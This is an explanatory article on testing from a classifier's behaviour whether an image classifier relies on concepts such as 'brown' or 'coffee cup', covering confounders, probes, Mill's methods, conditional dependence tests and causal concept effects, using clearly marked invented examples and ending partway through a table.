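# Testing from behaviour whether an image classifier relies on a concept such as "coffee cup" or "brown"

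## What it means for a classifier to rely on a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "coffee cup", "bowl" or "vase". Its makers usually judge it by how often the label is right, but this doesn't show what the label depends on. A classifier might label a photograph "coffee cup" because of the cup's outline, its brown colour, the saucer under it, or some pattern in the pixels that no person has a word for. One way to find out is a behavioural test, in which testers give the classifier chosen images and record its answers. The test requires no access to the classifier's inner workings.

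### From pixels to scores

A digital image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional classifier is a neural network that slides filters, which are small blocks of numbers, across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the output is large where the image matches the filter and small elsewhere. The outputs form new grids, further filters run over those, and pooling steps shrink the grids between some layers. A last layer combines what remains into one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Training sets the filters' numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled images until the right label tends to score highest. The notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks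 for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores, and a behavioural tester can treat it that way too.

Convolutional classifiers remain competitive with newer designs based on attention, a different way of combining information across an image. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) reports that a purely convolutional classifier reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a standard test of photograph classification, compared with 82.5% for the best attention-based network of about the same size.

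Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which rule it uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three work equally well on new pictures made the same way. The network had learned position, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its performance fell to chance.

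Their network was not convolutional, and a convolutional one could not have taken that particular shortcut, but it could take others. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, for example, the network can recognise them by the grass, a shortcut that fails when a cow is photographed on a beach.

### An invented coffee-cup classifier

Suppose a convolutional classifier has ten labels, one of which is "coffee cup". The classifier and all its numbers here are invented. Someone shows it a photograph of a brown mug, half full of coffee, with its handle to the right, on a saucer on a wooden table. It correctly labels the photograph "coffee cup", with a score of 0.86.

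Five features could explain that score: the cup shape, the visible handle, the brown colour, the visible coffee, and the table or saucer. The photograph contains all five, so the correct answer doesn't show which of them the classifier relied on.

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes its score or its answer. If someone recolours the mug white and the score drops to 0.70 (again invented), still the highest of the ten, the classifier relies on brown for its score but, in this photograph, not for its answer. Anyone reporting the result should say which they measured. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) look for features that "systematically influence" a model's predictions. The word "systematically" matters because an effect in a single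 photograph may be a quirk of that photograph.

A feature is necessary if the classifier does not give the answer without it, and sufficient if its presence makes the classifier give the answer. Both hold only over a stated range of images, so the claim that a handle is necessary can't be tested until the range is given. The handle might be necessary in photographs of empty mugs taken from the side, but not in photographs taken from above, where the coffee shows. A saucer might be sufficient in pictures of café tables, but not in pictures of a cupboard full of stacked crockery.

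Reliance does not require either property. If the classifier answers "coffee cup" whenever it gets a handle or visible coffee, neither is necessary, since the other will do. If it demands both together, neither is sufficient. (Both properties also come in degrees, which formulas can express as probabilities.)

Holding the rest of the image fixed is difficult. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a concept's effect by assuming that an experimenter can change one concept without changing any others, and notes that this assumption may fail where concepts exclude one another. A milder problem arises with coffee cups, because removing the coffee from a mug also exposes the inside wall, which has its own colour and shading.

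### Accompanying, encoding and changing the answer

The coffee-cup classifier relies on brown if brown changes its answer. People often confuse this with the claims that brown accompanies the answer or that the network encodes brown.

Brown accompanies the answer if brown cups appear more often among the images that the classifier calls coffee cups than among the rest. This can happen even if brown has no effect on the classifier's score. For example, many of the photographs may come from cafés that own brown crockery. The café is then a confounder, because it makes brown and the answer occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine street photographs in which cars and bicycles occur together with a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that still recognises bicycles from the bicycles themselves. Editing out the cars hardly changes its bicycle score.

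Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and flipping a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction. TCAV, an interpretability method that works from correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0. When they balanced the colours across the two kinds of bar, the TCAV score was zero.

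A network encodes brown if someone can read brown off its activations, the numbers its layers compute before the final scores. The usual tool is a probe, a simple second classifier trained to name the colour from those activations. A successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a probe could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. Its filters were still random, and it had not learned any task for which colour could be useful. Probe results can be just as misleading for trained networks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes an AlexNet that relies heavily on texture for its decisions, yet probes read shape from its convolutional layers more accurately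 than texture (77.9% against 65.6%).

A probe for colour can also mislead because it may respond to the kind of object rather than the colour in the image. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, turned photographs of 708 kinds of object grey and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour from ten options, including brown. In one family of networks, the probes were right 42% to 48% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The grey images still contained information about the kind of object, which partly predicts its usual colour, so a probe might well output "brown" for a grey photograph of a coffee bean.

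Probes can also miss information that affects a network's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped predictions, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from certain activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction.

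Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this gap between represented and used information as a recurring obstacle in the study of network internals. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. A behavioural test changes the image instead, so it directly shows whether brown changes the classifier's answer, but not whether the network encodes brown.

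### Making "brown" measurable

To change the brown in a picture, we first need a definition of "brown" that lets two people, or a short program, measure it the same way. At least three definitions are possible, and it is easy to find cases where they disagree.

"Brown" may refer to the pixel values of the object. The tester outlines the cup and applies a rule to the red, green and blue values inside the outline. *Network Dissection* (2017), a study of what individual units in networks respond to, uses images in which every pixel is labelled with one of eleven common colour names. With labels like that, a workable rule is to call a cup brown if more than half of its pixels are labelled "brown".

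"Brown" may mean the average hue of the whole image. By this measure, a photo of a white mug on a walnut table can count as brown, and a photo of a brown mug on a large blue tablecloth may not. Hue also cannot distinguish brown from orange, so any usable definition of brown has to include brightness. York University's *The Color Brown* shows an orange patch made on a screen from 254 units of red and 94 of green, next to a patch with half as much of each (127 and 47), which looks brown. Hue depends on the proportions between the colour values, which halving doesn't change, so both patches have a hue of about 22 degrees on the colour wheel.

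"Brown" may refer to pixel values or to the colour people see, which is a dark orange judged against its surroundings. The University of Colorado's *Color Perception* demonstrates this with a piece of orange paper that looks bright orange against black and brown against white. Suppose a tester swaps a white tabletop for a black one to find out whether the table affects how a classifier labels a coffee cup. Every pixel of the cup stays the same, but to a human viewer the cup may change from brown to orange. If so, the tester has changed only the table under the pixel definition, but both the table and the cup's colour under the perceptual one. Pixel values are easier to use because a program can set them exactly, but testing a claim about brown as people see it requires people to look at the edited images.

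### Making "coffee cup" measurable

"Coffee cup" is ambiguous in a different way. It may mean the object, a vessel for drinking coffee. It may mean the outline, which a solid black silhouette also has. Or it may mean the usual setting of saucer, spoon and table, most of which remains without the cup.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, and argues that a set of example images leaves the meaning open. He suggests that where a person sees a plane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, fifty photographs of coffee cups are also photographs of rounded, glossy, indoor objects with handles. A written definition helps, as do examples that separate the concept from these features, such as cups without handles, cups in a field, and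 jugs with handles.

### Checking the labels

People then have to apply the definition, and giving several of them the same images shows whether they apply it the same way.

In CUB, a widely used collection of 11,788 bird photographs, a single crowdworker supplied each label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that some workers might call a species' belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. That paper therefore used a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agreed on only about 82% of the pairs of image and attribute. A bird's pose often hides a leg or a tail that the voted label still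 lists. They conclude that a model that matches the voted labels much more than 82% of the time must be getting some of them from cues to the species, because not all the attributes are visible.

Raw agreement between annotators can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of AI-generated hateful images, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of their hateful-or-not labels, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With 4% observed disagreement, an alpha of 0.562 implies that chance alone would have produced only about 9%, because one label was much more common than the other. Similarly, if brown cups were rare in the test set, two annotators could agree on nearly every label by almost always writing "not brown".

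Colour and setting also seem to be among the harder things to label. Three people rated the concept labels in *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of the visual reasons that AI models give for their answers. Their overall agreement rate was 0.778, and their judgements varied more for simple properties such as colours, and for whole scenes, than for the levels in between. A single annotator may also be inconsistent. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the reference annotator relabelled 232 camera frames after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. But of the 161 frames that got a visibility class both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a coarse good-or-poor division. These results suggest labelling coffee cups "brown" or "not brown" rather than on a scale from tan to chocolate, and leaving out of the test any cup that people cannot agree on.

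### The order of work

Once the definitions are fixed, the tester states rival hypotheses, finds images for which they predict different answers, runs the classifier on those images, and revises the hypotheses. Li and colleagues have automated a loop like this, but it works just as well by hand.

The original photograph of the mug is no use here, because all five hypotheses predict "coffee cup" for it. Four other photographs do much better. The table gives the prediction of each hypothesis if that one feature alone decided the answer, with "brown" referring to the vessel's own pixels. (Coffee is itself brown, so on the whole-image definition the bowl of coffee would be a muddle.)

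| Feature that decides | Brown mug, empty, handle hidden, on grass | White jug with handle, empty, on a table | White mug, empty, handle showing, on grass | White bowl of coffee, on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup shape | yes | no | yes | no |
| Visible handle | no | yes | yes | no |
| Brown colour | yes | no | no | no |
| Visible coffee | no | no | no | yes |
| Table or saucer | no | yes | no | no |

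No two rows are alike, so if one of the five hypotheses is right, the tester can identify it from the answers. Suppose the invented classifier answers "coffee cup" only for the white mug with its handle showing. That matches no row, so the tester has to revise the hypotheses. A joint rule that requires both a cup shape and a handle would fit. So would a looser rule that nobody had considered at the start, which requires a cup shape plus either a handle or visible coffee. Both rules also give "coffee cup" for the original photograph, as the classifier did.

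These two rules predict different answers for a mug with coffee visible and its handle hidden, so the tester photographs one next. If the classifier does not answer "coffee cup", that rules out the looser rule and leaves the joint rule standing, at least for photographs of this sort. The tester would want a few dozen photographs of each kind before trusting the result. Some pairs of rival concepts may predict the same answer on every image that anyone manages to make.

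## Comparing correctly classified images that differ in a feature

The simplest behavioural test uses existing photographs. The tester runs the classifier on reliably labelled photographs, keeps the ones it classifies correctly, and sorts those by a feature. For the coffee-cup classifier and the colour brown, the tester separates the correctly classified brown cups from the correctly classified cups of other colours. The tester can then sort the same photographs by whether the cup has a handle, whether coffee is visible, or what the cup stands on, and look for anything that all the correctly classified photographs share.

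This takes little effort, but it is easy to conclude too much from the piles. What the tester can learn from them depends on which photographs went into the pool and on what happened with the ones the tester threw away.

### Mill's methods

Comparing correctly classified images is an application of the method of agreement, one of several rules for finding causes by comparing cases that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* (1843). According to this rule, if several cases of a phenomenon share only one circumstance, that circumstance is its cause (or an effect of it). Here the phenomenon is the answer "coffee cup" and the circumstances are features of the image. Suppose the classifier correctly labels an empty brown mug on grass, with its handle showing, and a brown cup on a table, full of coffee and with no handle. Apart from being cups, the two have only brown in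 common, so the method suggests that brown is the cause.

Mill's method of difference compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance, where the effect occurs in only one of them. That circumstance is then the cause or, in Mill's words, "an indispensable part of the cause". For example, two photographs might show the same model of mug in the same spot and light, brown in one and white in the other. If the classifier labels the brown mug "coffee cup" and the white one "vase", the difference in colour caused the difference in label, at least in this setting.

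Mill thought the method of difference far stronger than the method of agreement, and the only one by which direct experience could establish a cause with certainty. He observed that nature very seldom supplies two cases that differ in a single known respect, so the method suits experiments, where someone can introduce the change on purpose. When nobody can, investigators have to use the method of agreement. His example was Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. Investigators could not find another substance that matched it in every property but one, so they compared all the substances that split light this way and found that all were crystalline.

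Found photographs present much the same problem. If different people photograph a brown mug and a white mug, the pictures will also differ in lighting, angle, background and probably the shape of the mug. The closest thing to a natural pair may be two pictures from a shop's catalogue that shows one mug in six colours against the same backdrop, but a result from catalogue pictures may not hold for other photographs.

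A further weakness of the method of agreement, which Mill called its "characteristic imperfection", is that the same effect can have different causes on different occasions. In the two photographs above, the classifier may have answered "coffee cup" for the first because of the handle and for the second because of the visible coffee. Brown would then have affected neither answer. A classifier that follows an either-or rule, such as "handle or visible coffee", behaves this way. The method of difference avoids the problem because a matched pair shows the feature's effect in that picture, even if other features produce the same answer in other pictures.

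More photographs help if they vary. If ten correctly labelled cups have only brown in common, then either brown is the cause or nearly every photograph was labelled correctly for a different reason, and the second explanation becomes less plausible with each photograph added. Mill complained that people rely too much on the number of cases and too little on what each one excludes. He thought a single case that lacks a circumstance shared by all the others was worth more than any number of cases that exclude nothing. Five hundred photographs of brown mugs on café tables add very little to the first fifty, while one correctly labelled photograph of a brown mug in a field shows that the classifier can recognise a mug without the table. Mill also explained that we can recognise several causes at work when no circumstance is present in every case but "one or other of several always is".

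### What one photograph can rule out

A single photograph can refute the claim that a feature is necessary for a classifier's answer. If the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a white mug "coffee cup", brown is not necessary for that answer over any range of images that includes that photograph.

The classifier may still rely on brown. It might get 97% of brown mugs right and only 12% of white ones (invented figures), in which case brown would matter greatly without being strictly necessary. Brown might also affect the score without changing the answer, as it did for the recoloured mug.

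Now suppose that "bear" is another of the ten labels, and that the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a brown bear "bear". Brown is therefore not sufficient for "coffee cup". If the claim that brown is sufficient was only about pictures of crockery, however, the bear is irrelevant, and the tester needs something like a brown bowl that the classifier labels "bowl". The bear also doesn't show that brown is unimportant, since the classifier could still require both brown and a cup shape for "coffee cup".

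Both arguments hold whether or not the classifier was right, because they depend only on whether the image has the feature and which label the classifier gave it. A white vase that it wrongly labels "coffee cup" shows that brown isn't necessary just as well as the white mug does. A brown cup that it wrongly labels "vase" shows that brown isn't sufficient, and is more informative than the bear because it also shows that brown and cup shape together aren't sufficient. A tester who keeps only correctly classified images therefore discards counterexamples.

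Even if every correctly labelled cup has a visible handle, this doesn't prove that a handle is necessary or sufficient for the classifier to label an image "coffee cup". Perhaps every cup in the pool had a handle, so the classifier was never tested on a handleless one. Sufficiency is also untested, because jugs and saucepans have handles too and the tester hasn't checked how the classifier labels them. The correctly labelled photographs will also share many other properties. For example, they are probably all in focus.

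### How many photographs without an exception

A tester who has found no exceptions can still put a limit on how common they are likely to be. Suppose exceptions occur at some true rate p. The chance of drawing n images at random and meeting none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

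(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and so p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. If there are no exceptions among n images, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the exception rate is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 images, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300. Medical researchers use the rule when no cases of a side effect occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting such evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no cases does not show that a drug cannot cause the harm.

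To test whether a handle is necessary, the tester should apply the rule to cups without handles. If the classifier calls none of 60 such cups "coffee cup", the rate at which it gives that answer without a handle is probably below 5%. Finding that 60 correctly labelled cups all have handles shows only that handleless cups are probably less than 5% of correctly labelled cups, which is of little use if handleless cups are rare. If one cup in 50 lacks a handle, a classifier that ignores handles and labels every cup correctly would still produce 60 cups with handles about 30% of the time (0.98 to the power of 60). To test whether a feature is sufficient, the tester should use 60 images that have it.

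The images also have to be roughly a random sample from the stated range. Sixty pictures of one handleless cup provide hardly more evidence than one picture. The limit for the whole sample also doesn't apply to each part of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the 3/n rule also works within subgroups, such as patients of one age group, with n as the subgroup's size. If 300 pictures of handleless cups include only 40 taken from above, the limit for views from above is 3/40, or 7.5%.

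### Why the errors have to stay in

Keeping only the correct images does more damage than losing some counterexamples. It can create a relationship between two features that had none.

In an invented example, a pool of 400 photographs of coffee cups contains 100 each of brown cups with handles, brown cups without handles, non-brown cups with handles, and non-brown cups without handles. The classifier gets a cup right if it has a handle, is brown, or both, and wrong otherwise.

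| | Brown | Not brown |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | 100 of 100 correct | 100 of 100 correct |
| No handle | 100 of 100 correct | 0 of 100 correct |

In the pool, half of the cups with handles are brown, and so are half of the cups without, so the two features are independent. Among the 300 correct images, half of the cups with handles are still brown, but all of the handleless cups are. The correlation between handle and brown has gone from zero to −0.5 only because the tester removed the 100 cups that had neither feature. Statisticians call this collider bias, where two things that both affect whether a case gets into a sample become related inside the sample.

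A tester who sees only the 300 correctly classified images might wrongly conclude that handleless cups in general tend to be brown. They might also choose to investigate brown because two thirds of the correctly classified cups are brown, without knowing that half the cups in the pool were brown.

Suppose another classifier relies on neither handles nor brown and recognises every cup by its shape. Tested on a pool of 300 photographs that happens to contain no pale handleless cups, this classifier gets all 300 right. Its correct images have the same make-up as those of the either-or classifier: 100 with both features, 100 with only a handle and 100 that are only brown. The correct images therefore can't be used to distinguish the two classifiers, even though only the either-or classifier relies on these features.

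Including the misclassified images shows that the either-or classifier relies on brown. Across all 400 photographs, it is right about every brown cup but only half of the others. Brown raises its success rate from zero to 100% among cups without handles and makes no difference among cups with handles. So the tester should record the feature, the answer and the score for every image, including the mistakes.

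### Comparing scores within one true label

All 400 photographs in that example showed coffee cups, so differences in the true label could not affect the comparison. If the pool had also included bears, vases and bowls, brown might have been correlated with a high coffee-cup score only because brown was more common among the cups than among the other objects. The true label would then be a confounder, since it affects both what is in the picture and what a good classifier outputs.

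A statistical test that builds on this idea comes from Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It asks whether a feature and the classifier's score remain statistically dependent once the true label is fixed. In other words, among images that all show coffee cups, does knowing whether the cup is brown still help to predict the score? As a formula, the feature counts as relevant if

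p(score | feature, true label) ≠ p(score | true label).

Reimers and colleagues justify this comparison with a causal model. In the model, the true label influences each image's features and also the training set, and the network's weights come from training on that set. The weights and some of the image's features then produce the score. The test is meant to show whether the feature in question is one of them. It relies on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two things are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or something else causes both. The score can't cause the feature, because the network computes the score from an image that already has the feature. The only common cause in the model is the true label, and comparing images with the same label removes its influence. If the feature and the score are still statistically dependent, the feature must be affecting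 the score.

The test requires only the feature's value, the score and the true label for each image, so it also works for features that would be very hard to edit. Reimers and colleagues give the example of a skin blemish's symmetry. Making a symmetric blemish lopsided also changes its area, average colour and border length, and there are many ways to do it, each of which could change the score differently.

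Testing for dependence can be fairly simple. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) applied one version to skin images. They subtracted the class averages from each image's feature value and score, then correlated what was left. Next, they shuffled the values a thousand times, recomputing the correlation each time, and treated the real correlation as significant if it was stronger than 99% of the shuffled ones. This version detects only straight-line relationships. Other versions also detect curved ones but have more settings to choose.

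### Boxes and crosses

To try the test on a network with a known answer, Reimers, Runge and Denzler made small pictures of either a box or a cross and added random noise to each pixel separately. They trained a convolutional network on 10,000 of these pictures, and it classified new ones perfectly. The network had a single filter, three pixels by two, followed by a step that kept only the filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture. It therefore had to rely on one small pattern, which the researchers could identify by looking at the filter.

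Seven patterns of that size occur in every box and in no cross, so the network could have used any one of them to tell boxes from crosses. The researchers measured how strongly each pattern appeared in each image and compared this with the network's output. The squared correlation (r²), the share of the variation in the output that a straight-line relationship accounts for, was 1.000 for the pattern in the filter and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six. Anyone judging by correlation would have concluded that the network used all seven.

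They then fixed the true label by testing only boxes, in which every pattern is always present and its measured strength varies only with the noise. The strength of the filter's own pattern was still associated with the output, with a p-value that rounded to 0.000. (A p-value is the probability of a relationship at least this strong arising by chance if there were none.) The p-values for the other six patterns ranged from 0.384 to 0.980, all well above the threshold of 0.05, so the test identified only the correct pattern.

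This is a clear success, but on about the most favourable case one could design. The noise in each pixel was independent of the noise in every other, so within a class the different parts of an image were statistically independent, unlike those of a photograph.

### Everyday objects, sparrows and skin

The same paper applies the test to real photographs, where nobody knows the right answer. The largest experiment uses COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with objects from 80 classes. Reimers and colleagues tested two existing classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN. For each feature of the object, they counted the classes for which that feature was relevant to the classifier's score for the class.

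| Feature of the object | ML-GCN (of 80 classes) | SRN (of 80 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half of the image | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half of the image | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

Much of this is reassuring, since bigger objects should be easier to recognise, and ML-GCN's training included random left-right flips, which should have made horizontal position matter less than vertical position. The significance threshold was 0.001, so chance alone would produce fewer than one false alarm, on average, in a row of 80. The researchers conclude that neither classifier recognises objects independently of where they are, and they prefer ML-GCN because position was relevant for fewer of its classes.

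The vertical result may have another explanation. In a photograph of a street, a car higher up in the picture is usually further away and therefore smaller, and area was relevant to nearly every class. A classifier that relied on size but not on height in the frame could therefore produce some of those 51 positives. The test did not find area relevant for toasters and hairdryers. The researchers suggest that the network may recognise these from context, but the test may simply have had too little data to detect an effect, since each appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class.

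The same problem is more serious in the bird experiment, which tests a classifier that tells white-crowned sparrows from white-throated sparrows. Bird guides distinguish the white-throated species by its yellow lores (the patches between eye and beak) and white throat markings. The researchers tested the area and average hue of both markings on all 120 available images. None of the four features was significant, with p-values from 0.330 to 0.446, and the researchers concluded that neither marking's size or colour was relevant to the classifier. They didn't find this surprising, since networks often use features that people find hard to interpret.

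That conclusion is too strong for 120 images. Even an ordinary correlation test on a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.25 about one time in five. A more serious problem is that fixing the species removes the difference a birdwatcher would use. Yellow lores are nearly always present in one species and absent in the other, so their presence hardly varies within either species. The test can therefore measure whether larger or yellower lores get higher scores, but it can hardly test whether the classifier checks for their presence. Similarly, if every cup in the pool had a handle and nothing else did, the test could not detect even heavy reliance on handles.

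The last experiment in the 2020 paper tested whether a prize-winning skin lesion classifier relies on the symmetry of a lesion's outline. Dermatologists use symmetry as one sign for or against melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Symmetry was not relevant to the classifier's melanoma score (p = 0.632) but was relevant to its score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022). The authors present this as a result on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 lesion images, but they evaluated the feature on the validation set of a 2017 skin-imaging competition.

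A year later, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues got the opposite result. They retrained several versions of the same classifier design and tested them on HAM10000 itself, taking the majority vote of three different dependence tests. Asymmetry was relevant for all nine melanoma versions and none of the six seborrheic keratosis versions. The images, the trained networks and the dependence tests had all changed, so it is hard to know which of these caused the reversal, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single p-value of 0.022.

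The three tests also often disagreed with each other. For the number of different visible structures inside a lesion, the straight-line test was positive for 4 of 23 classifier outputs, while one of the tests for curved relationships was positive for 20. The researchers took this to mean that lesions with many structures are harder to classify, but not more likely to get any particular label. They may be right, but some disagreement between tests is unavoidable. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (2022), cite a proof by Shah and Peters that no such test is valid for every distribution of continuous data. Every test will therefore report a dependence that isn't there in some cases, which is why the group takes a vote among several tests.

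### Brown cups on wooden tables

The causal argument behind the test assumes that an image can be divided into the feature under test and other features that are independent of it. If brown is connected to the rest of the picture only through the true label, holding the label constant is enough to isolate its effect. But if brown cups also tend to stand on wooden tables, a difference in the classifier's behaviour could come from the tables rather than the colour, and more data won't solve this problem.

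In an invented example, a pool has 200 photographs of coffee cups, half brown and half white, and most of the brown ones come from a café with wooden tables. The cup's colour does not affect the classifier's score, which is 0.90 for a cup on wood and 0.60 for a cup on anything else.

| | On wood | Not on wood | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown cup | 80 images, score 0.90 | 20 images, score 0.60 | 0.84 |
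| White cup | 20 images, score 0.90 | 80 images, score 0.60 | 0.66 |

Every image has the same true label, and brown cups still score 0.18 higher on average. Brown would count as relevant under this test, and with 200 images the result would be highly significant. Yet painting every cup white would not change any score. The model left out the café, which is a common cause of the cup's colour and the score.

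The opposite mistake is possible too. Suppose that brown really does raise the score by 0.18, and that wood lowers it by 0.30. In the same pool, the two effects cancel exactly and brown and white cups get the same average score, so the straight-line test would find nothing. (A test that looks at the whole spread of scores might still notice a difference.)

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that features meaningful to people "are not orthogonal", and give the example that the length of a lesion's border contains information about its area. Their results include a more striking case, which involves the image's number in the archive. As a check, they ran the test on this number and three other features that should be nearly useless for diagnosis, including the lesion's angle in the picture. They report that the majority vote wrongly found a feature relevant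 in only 2 of 92 cases, although their detailed results show a third case. The two they counted both involved the archive number.

The classifier never receives an image's archive number, and renumbering the archive wouldn't affect any score. But images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number probably correlates with a clinic's camera or lighting, whose effects are visible in the image. The same caution applies to the patient's age, which was relevant for 20 of the 23 outputs. The age came from the patient's record, and the researchers suggest that a network could estimate it from signs such as body hair. The caution also applies to the coloured patches beside some lesions, which were relevant for 22 of the 23 outputs. Most of the images in that experiment came from a single study of moles in children, and many of those had patches, so images with and without a patch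 may also differ in the patient's age and the equipment used.

By 2022 the group was making a more modest claim for its method. The original paper calls a feature relevant if it causes the prediction. Penzel and colleagues write that the method cannot detect whether changing the feature would change the prediction, only whether information in the feature reaches it. On that reading, a positive result for the archive number is no mistake. It is also no evidence of reliance, as the word is used for the coffee-cup classifier. (The test also can't separate a feature from a reversible rewriting of it, such as its logarithm.)

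In the café example, the tester can hold the table fixed as well as the true label, and compare brown and white cups first on wood and then elsewhere. Both colours score 0.90 on wood and 0.60 elsewhere, so the apparent effect of brown disappears. But this requires someone to have thought of the table, and nobody will think to hold fixed a confounder they have no word for. It also depends on the pool containing white cups on wood and brown cups elsewhere, and here there are 20 of each. If every brown cup stood on wood and every white one stood elsewhere, no analysis of those photographs could separate the effect of colour from that of the table.

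Mill saw the same difficulty with another of his methods, which is used to find quantities that rise and fall together. He pointed out that such quantities may share a common cause, and that we can check this by changing one and seeing whether the other changes. With photographs, that means recolouring the cup without changing the table.

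## Changing one concept in an image and keeping the rest

In the 200 photographs of cups, brown cups scored 0.18 higher than white ones only because most of the brown ones stood on wood. Suppose the tester edits each photograph to make two versions, one with the cup brown and one with the same cup white, on the same table. A cup on wood scores 0.90 in both versions and a cup elsewhere scores 0.60 in both, so the gap disappears. This works even if the tester didn't record the tables or know that they affect the score.

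Editing works here because the tester chooses the colour. In the found photographs, the café chose both the crockery and the wooden tables. With editing, the brown and white versions have exactly the same mix of tables, lighting, camera angles and anything else that nobody recorded. An estimate from found images has to correct for each of these separately. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* points out that existing estimators usually assume that the annotations include every confounder, which is rarely true. It proposes a model that learns the missing confounders from the images, but a tester who can edit the images well doesn't need it.

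### The average concept effect

Goyal and colleagues express the result of such a test as a single number, which they call CaCE:

average concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is an image, and f(I) is the classifier's score for one label, such as "coffee cup". C is the concept, with 1 for present (the cup is brown) and 0 for absent (the cup is white). The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the tester sets C to that value rather than selecting images that already have it. E is the mean over the pool of images. So the first term is the mean score after the tester makes every cup brown, and the second is the mean score after the tester makes them all white.

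In the café pool, both terms are (100 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.75, so the effect is zero. Without the "do", the formula compares cups that were already brown with cups that were already white and gives 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18.

The size of the effect depends on the pool of images as well as the classifier. Suppose f(I) is 1 when the invented classifier, which recognises a cup if it has a handle or is brown, answers "coffee cup", and 0 when it gives any other answer. If half the cups in the pool have handles, making every cup brown raises the mean of f(I) from 0.5 to 1, so the effect of brown is 0.5. If nine tenths of them have handles, the effect is only 0.1. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in the mean, for instance if brown raises the score on a white tablecloth and lowers it on a dark table, so the tester should keep the difference for each image as well as the mean.

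When a concept has more than two values, researchers have to state which values they are comparing, because "not brown" could mean white, blue or green. Goyal and colleagues compare one chosen value either with another or with all the others together.

### Bars, digits and bathrooms

A computer drew the images for the coloured-bars experiment, so Goyal and colleagues could redraw any bar in the other colour with the same position and width. They did this for every test image and averaged the changes in the network's score. The average was zero, although the correlation-based method TCAV had given colour a score of 1.0. They then made more sets of bars with different colour balances, some so uneven that the network began to rely on colour.

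Most photographs can't be redrawn on request, so the group also tried to estimate the effect with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then draws an image from the code. Theirs took the concept as an extra input that could be set to on or off. For one estimate ("two drawings" in the table), they drew a pair of images from the same random code, one with the concept on and one with it off. For the other ("photo and redrawing"), they encoded an existing image, redrew it with the concept setting reversed, and compared the redrawing with the original.

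To check the estimates on images closer to photographs, they pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks did not use the object.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Two drawings | Photo and redrawing | Difference in found images | TCAV |
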